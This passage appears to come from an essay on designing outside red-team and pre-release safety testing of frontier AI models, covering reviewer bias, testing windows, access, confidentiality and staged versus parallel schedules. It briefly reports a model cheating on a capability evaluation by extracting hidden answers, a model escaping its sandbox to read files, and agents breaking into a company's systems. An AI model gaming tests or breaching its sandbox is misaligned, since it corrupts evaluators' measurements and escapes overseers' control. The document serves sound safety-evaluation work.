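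That deeper work led to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The models had become more capable since the February report and were probably closer to the threshold, so METR's extra access may not explain this disagreement.

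More access doesn't remove the influence of the developer's framing. A reviewer who starts with a list of nine ways a model might cause harm will probably spend most of the time on those nine and can easily overlook a tenth, particularly if the sections on the nine are well argued.

### Writing expectations down first

Reviewers can partly remedy this by writing down, before they read the developer's conclusion, which tests they would want and what results would change their minds. This applies linear sequential unmasking, the procedure for forensic examiners, to reviewing a developer's argument.

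The organiser first gives the reviewer the question, the model's intended use and a description of the likely attackers. After the reviewer files the list, the organiser hands over the developer's tests and results, and then the developer's conclusion. Suppose the developer of the chat assistant from the earlier example believes that the assistant won't write malware. Before seeing the results, the reviewer decides that an attack success rate above 1% on any kind of request would be unacceptable.

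| Test the reviewer wanted | What the developer's file contains | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests in English | No successes in 500 attempts | Check a sample of the responses |
| Requests in less common languages | No successes in 20 attempts | Ask for at least 300 attempts |
| Requests split into harmless-looking pieces | Nothing | Ask for the test |

If all 500 attempts fail, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.6%. If all 20 fail, the limit is about 15%. Without the list, the reviewer might have spent the week checking the 500 English requests and never noticed that nobody had tried splitting them.

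The standard for each result matters as much as the list of tests. The lowest answer option in the staff survey was "below 50%". A reviewer who had first written, "I would want employees to put the chance below 5%," would easily have seen that the survey couldn't show this.

METR's checklist is the closest existing example of writing expectations down first, but METR sent it after receiving a draft of Anthropic's report, and a few METR staff had commented informally on earlier drafts. No study seems to have tested whether this practice improves reviews of AI models. The argument for it relies on evidence about anchoring and on what forensic scientists do.

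The main drawback is the time the list takes the reviewer. METR had ten working days between receiving the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and sending Anthropic its first draft, so spending two days on a list would have used a fifth of them. Some of that effort would be wasted on tests that the developer had already run or that couldn't work on its system. The reviewer can change the list after reading the file, but the original has to stay on record, as with a red team's first report.

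Running the missing tests may cost far more than listing them. If the reviewer asks for them two days before release, the developer will probably refuse or rush them. It is better to collect the list while the developer is still planning its experiments, as OpenAI did with its rehearsal on o4-mini. Developers can also commit to their risk thresholds early. METR suggests that they publish the thresholds, or at least share them with outside reviewers, before running the tests that will use them.

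Reviewers can still share the developer's blind spots, especially if they come from the same small field. A regular reviewer may also know the developer's usual argument too well to write a fresh list. For an important release, the organiser could ask someone new to write a separate list and have the regular reviewer check the file against both. The published review should include the lists and name any test that nobody ran.

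## What each design costs in time, access and coordination

### The Lucent trial

A randomised trial at Lucent gives a rough idea of what staging costs. Porter and colleagues ran it for 18 months in 1994 and 1995, on the project where they had rejected capture–recapture. The developers were writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, for engineers working on Lucent's telephone switches. Each time a developer finished a piece of code, about 300 lines on average, the researchers randomly chose how many teams would inspect it and how many reviewers each team would have. If there were two teams, the researchers also randomly chose whether both would inspect the same unrepaired code or the developer would fix the defects the first team found before the second team began.

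The trial covered 88 inspections. The wait in the table is the time from the author's request to the end of the last team's meeting, excluding days off.

| Arrangement | Reviewers per team | Inspections | Median wait, in working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 1, 2 or 4 | 46 | About 10 |
| Two teams in parallel | 1 or 2 | 33 | About 10 |
| Two teams in series, with repairs between | 1 | 5 | About 10 |
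| Two teams in series, with repairs between | 2 | 4 | 20 |

Reviewers generally spent no more than two hours preparing for an inspection, so most of those ten days went to waiting for gaps in people's calendars. Two-person teams working in series took twice as long but didn't use more of the reviewers' time. The hours of work depended on the total number of reviewers, regardless of whether they formed one team or two or whether the author made repairs in between.

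The serial arrangement did affect the developers who wrote the code. They normally saved repairs for slow periods, but now had to schedule them while a second team waited. Some felt they were doing twice as much work. Before the trial, the researchers had agreed with the developers to drop any arrangement that endangered the project, and in early 1995 they dropped both serial arrangements. That is why there are only nine serial inspections, and why the median of 20 days is based on four inspections.

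The serial teams did not reliably find more defects. Two-person teams seemed to do better with repairs between inspections than without them, but the serial inspections took place at the start of the project, when defects were more common. The advantage disappeared when Porter and colleagues compared inspections from the same period.

This is weak evidence that staging has no benefit. Even adding a second two-person team made no reliable difference to the number of defects found, although two teams inspecting the same code hardly ever found the same ones. With so little overlap, two teams should find more defects than one team. Either reviewers worked less well when two teams inspected the same code, or the number of defects varied so much between pieces of code that the trial couldn't detect a moderate benefit.

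Repairing the first team's findings saves the second team from rediscovering them. The teams' findings barely overlapped at Lucent, so the serial arrangement also had little chance to help there. It could save much more work for red teams that all start with the same popular jailbreaks.

The doubled wait shouldn't be applied directly to AI models either. A red team that tests for two weeks spends most of that time working, so putting two such teams in series doubles the calendar time even if nobody has to wait. Any wait for the second team or for repairs adds to that. Lucent's experience suggests that this extra wait can be long and hard to predict, and the size of the wait there surprised Porter and colleagues.

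### How long outside testers have had

In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine new models. The Decoder's summary of the report contrasts this with six months of testing for GPT-4, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers sometimes had less than a week.

The testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed vary more than this suggests. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected these periods, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. Most entries quote a developer's or tester's own report.

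| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

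METR had three weeks with o3, but OpenAI may have given other testers less time, so the press accounts could still be accurate. The figures also don't show a steady trend. They cover only published durations, and a tester who received a model a week before release may not have spent the whole week on it.

Some testers get no time with a model before its release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes a Financial Times report that the British institute had no access to the model before it was released in September 2026, although similar American organisations did. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the decision caused concern inside the British government.

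A short window can leave a tester with nothing to report. Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ahead of the model's release on 5 February. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. Charnock and colleagues write that, generally, testers with three weeks or less mostly have to use methods they already have and seldom have time to rerun failed tests.

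Evaluators also need time to work out what their results mean. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers neither figure robust. A schedule that ends when the last test finishes leaves no time to discover problems like this.

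The developer then needs time to respond. METR first received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. A later team waiting for those results would have had six days to use them before the release.

Staged work is much easier to fit in if it starts earlier. The British institute and OpenAI could spend four months on testing and repair partly because the institute was able to attack prototypes of the safeguards before the product was finished.

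### Twenty working days

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives a figure for how long testing should take, although it isn't a firm legal minimum. The chapter is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models.

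Developers who sign the Code commit to giving testing teams enough time to design, adapt, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues overstate this by calling it a requirement. A developer could argue that a familiar test of a slightly updated model needs less time, but it would be harder to argue that three days are enough for a new kind of test on a much more capable model.

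Twenty working days is four weeks. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 comes close to that, since METR first received it exactly four weeks before release. METR's evaluation took three of those weeks, and it is unclear whether METR kept its access until the release.

Under the same commitment, testing teams should have enough computing power to run tests in parallel and repeat them, engineers to help fix faulty tests and, where appropriate, access to the model's internals and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

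Signatories must also use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code doesn't prescribe parallel or sequential testing, but the 20-day figure means the choice greatly affects the schedule. If three teams each get 20 working days, testing takes four weeks in parallel and twelve in sequence.

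### Access for several teams at once

Three parallel teams need three sets of accounts, permissions and technical support in the same week. They may use no more computing in total than if they worked one after another, but the developer has to provide it all at once. This can be awkward just before a release, when its own staff are also testing the model.

Teams that only send queries can share one running copy of the model through separate accounts, but teams that retrain the model each need their own copy, since one team's training would otherwise change what the others are testing. A team may also need more than one version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final model and a "railfree" version. With three teams and two versions each, the developer would have six setups to secure and keep consistent.

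Deeper access brings more serious risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can help an outsider reconstruct parts of its design. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened what, and access limited to what each tester needs. If the material is too sensitive to send out, testers can read it in a supervised room at the developer's offices. All these measures take time from staff who know how to set them up, and a developer may have few such staff.

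Security has also become stricter. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing. For GPT-6 Astra, it encrypted the saved versions of the model and began monitoring all internal work in which Astra models used tools, with staff on call to stop anything suspicious. Under the EU's Code, developers should keep a register of every stored copy of an unreleased model's parameters and check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who might gain access to them.

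A parallel round gives more people access at once, but a series can leave some people knowing about many more flaws. Suppose three teams of five people each find ten flaws, with no overlap between teams. In a parallel round, 15 people have access at the same time and each knows ten flaws. In a series with full handovers, only five people have access at a time, but the last team ends up knowing all 30. A leak from that team could expose three times as many flaws as a leak from any blind team. An information barrier therefore helps security as well as independence.

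The developer's records can weaken that barrier. If it stores every team's prompts, an employee who can read them might mention one team's discovery to another, or start repairing a flaw before the other teams have finished. Signatories of the EU's Code agree not to store or analyse outside evaluators' test runs without permission. OpenAI says it offers outside testers zero data retention where they need it.

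*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic began keeping all users' prompts to Claude Fable 5, a released model, for 30 days, some evaluators responded by holding back their private test questions.

But a developer that keeps no records can't easily spot a tester who is misusing the model. One compromise is to let a security officer see automated alerts and, if necessary, the prompts that triggered them. The officer shouldn't work with the testers or on repairs, and the coordinator should log everything the officer opens.

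The test computers need checking too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that during external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. If two blind teams kept their notes on the same server, a similar weakness could let one team's model read the other's findings.

Teams working in series need a stable version of the model for longer than parallel teams do. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change so much during 20 working days that the tested version is no longer close enough to the released one. With three two-week stages, the first team's version would be six weeks old by the end. The developer can keep that version running for comparison, but this uses computing power it may want for the newer one. If the developer updates the model between stages instead,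 the organiser can't tell whether a later team missed a flaw or the update removed it.

### Contracts and the right to publish

OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Under these agreements, the tester's findings and the agreement's terms are confidential, and OpenAI must approve what testers publish. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

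These terms bar teams from sharing findings with each other, which would help keep blind teams apart but hinder a sequential review. Team A would need OpenAI's permission to give Team B a handover, so OpenAI would control what Team B learned. An organiser can avoid this by naming the coordinator in every contract and allowing them to receive all the findings and pass them on according to an agreed schedule.

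The definition of an unreleased model also affects what a team can publish. In one excerpt, it includes versions and snapshots that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date. If a team finds a flaw in an early version and OpenAI repairs it before release, the flawed version may never become public, and the finding could remain confidential even after the repaired model is on sale. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Readers who want to know how much a repair improved the model may therefore have to wait for OpenAI's approval or for the two years to pass.

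METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on informal trust. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before it was published. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and it reports that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, although it strongly supports trying out such arrangements.

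It would be better to put that informal understanding in the contract. The developer could have five working days to ask for specific passages to be removed, giving a reason for each, but could not change a conclusion. The published report would mark each removal. In a parallel round, the legal staff would receive three reports at once, so the organiser should book their time in advance.

Under the glossary of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), an outside evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and must be free from its control when reaching conclusions. The definition doesn't specify whether a single fee, or free use of a model, counts as financial dependence. A firm that gets most of its income from one developer would struggle to claim independence from it. Some of OpenAI's outside assessors decline the payment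 it offers. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it does accept free access to and use of the models.

### Finding the teams and running the barrier

A blind round with three teams requires three qualified groups that are free in the same weeks. There may be few to choose from. One group, METR, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and also tests some models without their developers' involvement. Two developers planning releases for the same month may want the same people.

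Another drawback of sharing specialists is that a group working for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another, as Charnock and colleagues note. A tester who has learned how one company's filters work will still know this when testing a rival's. Separate staff for each developer would reduce the risk, but a small group may not have enough people.

A series needs only one team at a time, but each team has to be free when the previous one finishes. If Team A runs a week late, Team B may already have started work for another developer. In a parallel round, a late team delays the merged report but doesn't disturb the other teams. Lucent had a regular pool of 11 reviewers and called in six more at busy times. A red-team organiser could similarly pay a spare team to stay available.

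Recruitment should start well before the model is ready to test. The EU's Code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of an early search for evaluators, so the search could take as long as the testing.

Somebody also has to run the barrier, and it isn't obvious who inside a developer could do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero. These scores measure what the companies have put in writing, so some may have suitable people whom their policies don't mention. But an organiser can't assume that the developer has an office independent enough to keep secrets from the managers who want to release the model.

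The Lucent trial handled coordination well by giving it to Harvey Siy, one of the researchers. He joined the project without any development duties, so he had no product deadline to meet and no code of his own to defend. He drew the review teams at random, prepared their materials, checked the records and attended 125 of the 130 meetings.

For an AI model, the coordinator could come from an outside organisation, with a contact at the developer who arranges accounts and technical help but sees no findings. If the coordinator has to be an employee, they shouldn't report to whoever decides on the release. Either way, the budget should have a separate line for the coordinator's time. Adding the job to a project manager's other duties is risky, because that person probably talks to all the teams and wants the release to happen on time.

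### A budget for three teams

Suppose a developer has four weeks between the first testable version and the release decision. Three five-person teams each need two weeks of testing, or six team-weeks in all. Contracts and accounts are ready on the first morning. After a team reports, the developer takes one week to merge the findings and repair the flaws, working on a separate copy while any remaining testing continues. A repair counts as tested if an outside team later attacks a version that contains it.

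In the parallel plan, all three teams test the same version in weeks 1 and 2. The developer finishes the repairs by the end of week 3, but no team has time left to test them.

In the serial plan, Team A works in weeks 1 and 2, Team B in weeks 3 and 4, and Team C in weeks 5 and 6. The repairs for each team's findings go into the model halfway through the next team's stage. This plan misses the deadline by two weeks. If the organiser stops it at the deadline, after week 4, Team C never starts and nobody tests the repairs for Team B's findings.

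In the mixed plan, Teams A and B work blind in week 1. On the Monday of week 2, the coordinator merges their reports, and the two teams spend the rest of the week developing the most promising attacks together. Meanwhile, the developer repairs the flaws found in week 1. Team C, which has seen none of the findings, attacks the repaired model in weeks 3 and 4. At the start of week 4, the developer adds repairs for the flaws found in week 2, and the coordinator tells Team C that the version has changed but not why.

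| | All parallel | All in series | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing ends | Day 14 | Day 42 | Day 28 |
| Last repairs ready | Day 21 | Day 49 | Day 35 |
| Team-weeks | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Most teams with access at once | 3 (15 people) | 1 (5 people) | 2 (10 people) |
| Coordinator's time | 3 weeks | 7 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Repairs no outside team tests | All of them | Team C's | Team C's |

If the teams charge by the week, all three plans have the same fees. The parallel plan is the fastest and needs the least of the coordinator's time, but it leaves every repair untested. The serial plan is the easiest to secure because there is only one team to supervise at a time, but it takes longer than the window allows.

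The mixed plan fits, but its blind stage is shorter. Only two teams work blind on the same version, for one week each, so they will probably find fewer flaws than three teams working separately for two weeks. Any estimate of the remaining flaws based on the overlap between the two teams' findings would also be very rough.

A fourth option is for one of the teams to return in week 4, after a parallel round, to attack the repaired model. This adds a seventh team-week, or about 17% more team time, and still ends on day 28. It keeps the full blind round and tests all of that round's repairs. But the returning team already knows the model, and no team gets a week to build on the others' discoveries. If the developer can safely give three teams access at once, this may well be a better use of four weeks than the mixed plan.

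The results depend heavily on how quickly the developer makes repairs. If each batch takes two weeks instead of one, the parallel plan's repairs are ready only on day 28, which leaves no time for the extra week of testing. In the mixed plan, Team C gets the first repairs at the start of week 4 and never sees the repairs for the flaws from week 2.

Waiting between stages could make the serial plan much longer. At Lucent, two-person teams working in series took about ten working days longer than those working in parallel. If each of the two handovers between red teams added the same delay, the serial plan's testing would end on day 70. Nobody seems to have measured how long red teams wait, so an organiser who chooses the serial plan should get each team to commit to its dates before the first team starts.

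The mixed plan has less slack than it appears to have in the table. If the first repairs are three days late, Team C either loses three of its ten working days or spends them attacking the old version. Team C also finishes on the day of the release decision, so if it reports a serious flaw that afternoon, the developer must either delay the release or ship a repair that no outsider has tested. An interim report from Team C at the end of week 3 would give the developer a week to repair the flaws found by then, although those repairs would still ship without outside testing.
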